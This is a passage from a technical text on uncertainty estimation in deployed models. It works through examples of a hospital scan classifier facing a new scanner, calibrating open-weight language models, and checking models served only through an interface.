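The work of approving a retrained network can matter more than the computing needed to train it. Suppose an old and a new network each misclassify 40 of 1,000 test scans, but only 20 of the errors are the same. Accuracy hasn't changed, yet the new network misclassifies 20 scans that the old one classified correctly. Whoever approved the old network has to review those 20 scans before approving the new one.

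The owner of an approved network can keep its predictions and train several others only to raise an alarm when they disagree with it. This provides the benefit of an ensemble's diversity, but it takes as much computing as a full ensemble and needs the labelled training data.

### A validated medical classifier

Suppose a hospital uses an approved scan classifier and has its weights and many unlabelled scans. The hospital has just bought a new type of scanner, which produces 500 of the 10,000 scans it processes each month. The classifier is wrong on 4% of the usual scans and 15% of those from the new scanner, which makes 380 + 75 = 455 errors a month.

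The hospital could attach a distance score, with a threshold set on held-out scans from the usual scanners so that it flags 1% of ordinary scans. Suppose it also flags 60% of scans from the new scanner. Radiologists then review 95 + 300 = 395 scans. If the score is unrelated to errors within each group, they find about 49 errors, compared with 18 if they reviewed 395 scans at random. The score is well worth adding, but it misses about nine tenths of the errors, nearly all on scans from the usual scanners. Low softmax confidence may flag some of these, so the hospital should test it as a second reason for review.

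If the hospital plans to keep using the new scanner, retraining is the better long-term solution. If adding labelled scans from it to the training set lowers the error rate on such scans to 5%, retraining would prevent 50 errors a month, about as many as the alarm found, without 300 extra reviews. The sensible order is to attach the module now, use the flagged scans to decide what to label, and retrain once there are enough labels to justify a new approval. Until then, the hospital should leave the classifier's own probabilities unchanged, since the unlabelled scans provide no evidence that corrected probabilities would be better.

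### A language model with open weights

Someone who has downloaded a language model usually chooses between attaching a module and fine-tuning the model, depending on how they will use the uncertainty estimates.

If the model picks one of a fixed set of answers and the user has labelled examples, fine-tuning with a calibration penalty is better supported by evidence than GAPA. The user probably intends to fine-tune anyway, so adding the penalty takes little extra work. Temperature scaling on a few hundred labelled examples is the obvious thing to try first.

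Without labels, a module can still flag documents that differ from a chosen reference set, such as the contracts on which a company has tested the model. A Mahalanobis distance needs far less storage than GAPA, so GAPA is worth using only if it performs better on the company's own documents. Neither score reliably detects false claims, because a false claim in the style of an ordinary contract may well produce activations similar to those from the reference set.

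Averaging over a passage can also hide uncertainty about a single important word. If 95 tokens have an uncertainty of 0.1 and one doubtful name has an uncertainty of 1, the average over the 96 tokens is 0.109, barely above the 0.1 for a passage with no doubtful name. To check individual facts, one would have to score the relevant tokens separately and test those scores on verified answers.

### A model behind an interface

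If a model can be used only through an interface, nobody outside the company that runs it can attach GAPA or a Laplace approximation, because both need values from inside the network. The remaining options depend on what the interface returns.

If the interface returns a probability for every class, temperature scaling still works, because the logarithms of the probabilities equal the logits apart from a constant that doesn't affect the softmax. With a temperature of 2, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. If the interface also returns embeddings, the user can compute distances, or fit the fixed-mean Gaussian process that Ortega and colleagues tried with CLIP. On ten classes, the Gaussian process improved negative log-likelihood from 0.351 to 0.339 but worsened ECE from 0.011 to 0.039.

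If the interface returns only text or a class, the user can pass the inputs through a separate open network and measure how far each one is from inputs on which the service has already proved reliable. This distance measures how unusual an input is compared with the user's own tests, but it may miss inputs that only the hidden model handles badly.

The company may also replace the model at any time. This can invalidate a fitted temperature or a conformal prediction set, although it doesn't affect the false-alarm rate of a score computed with the user's own network. The user should therefore regularly resend a fixed set of labelled questions. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 90%, chance variation is about 1.3 percentage points, so a fall to 86% would be a strong sign that something had changed. If the service often fails this check, the realistic substitute for retraining is to move the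 task to an open model that the user can store, test and keep unchanged.
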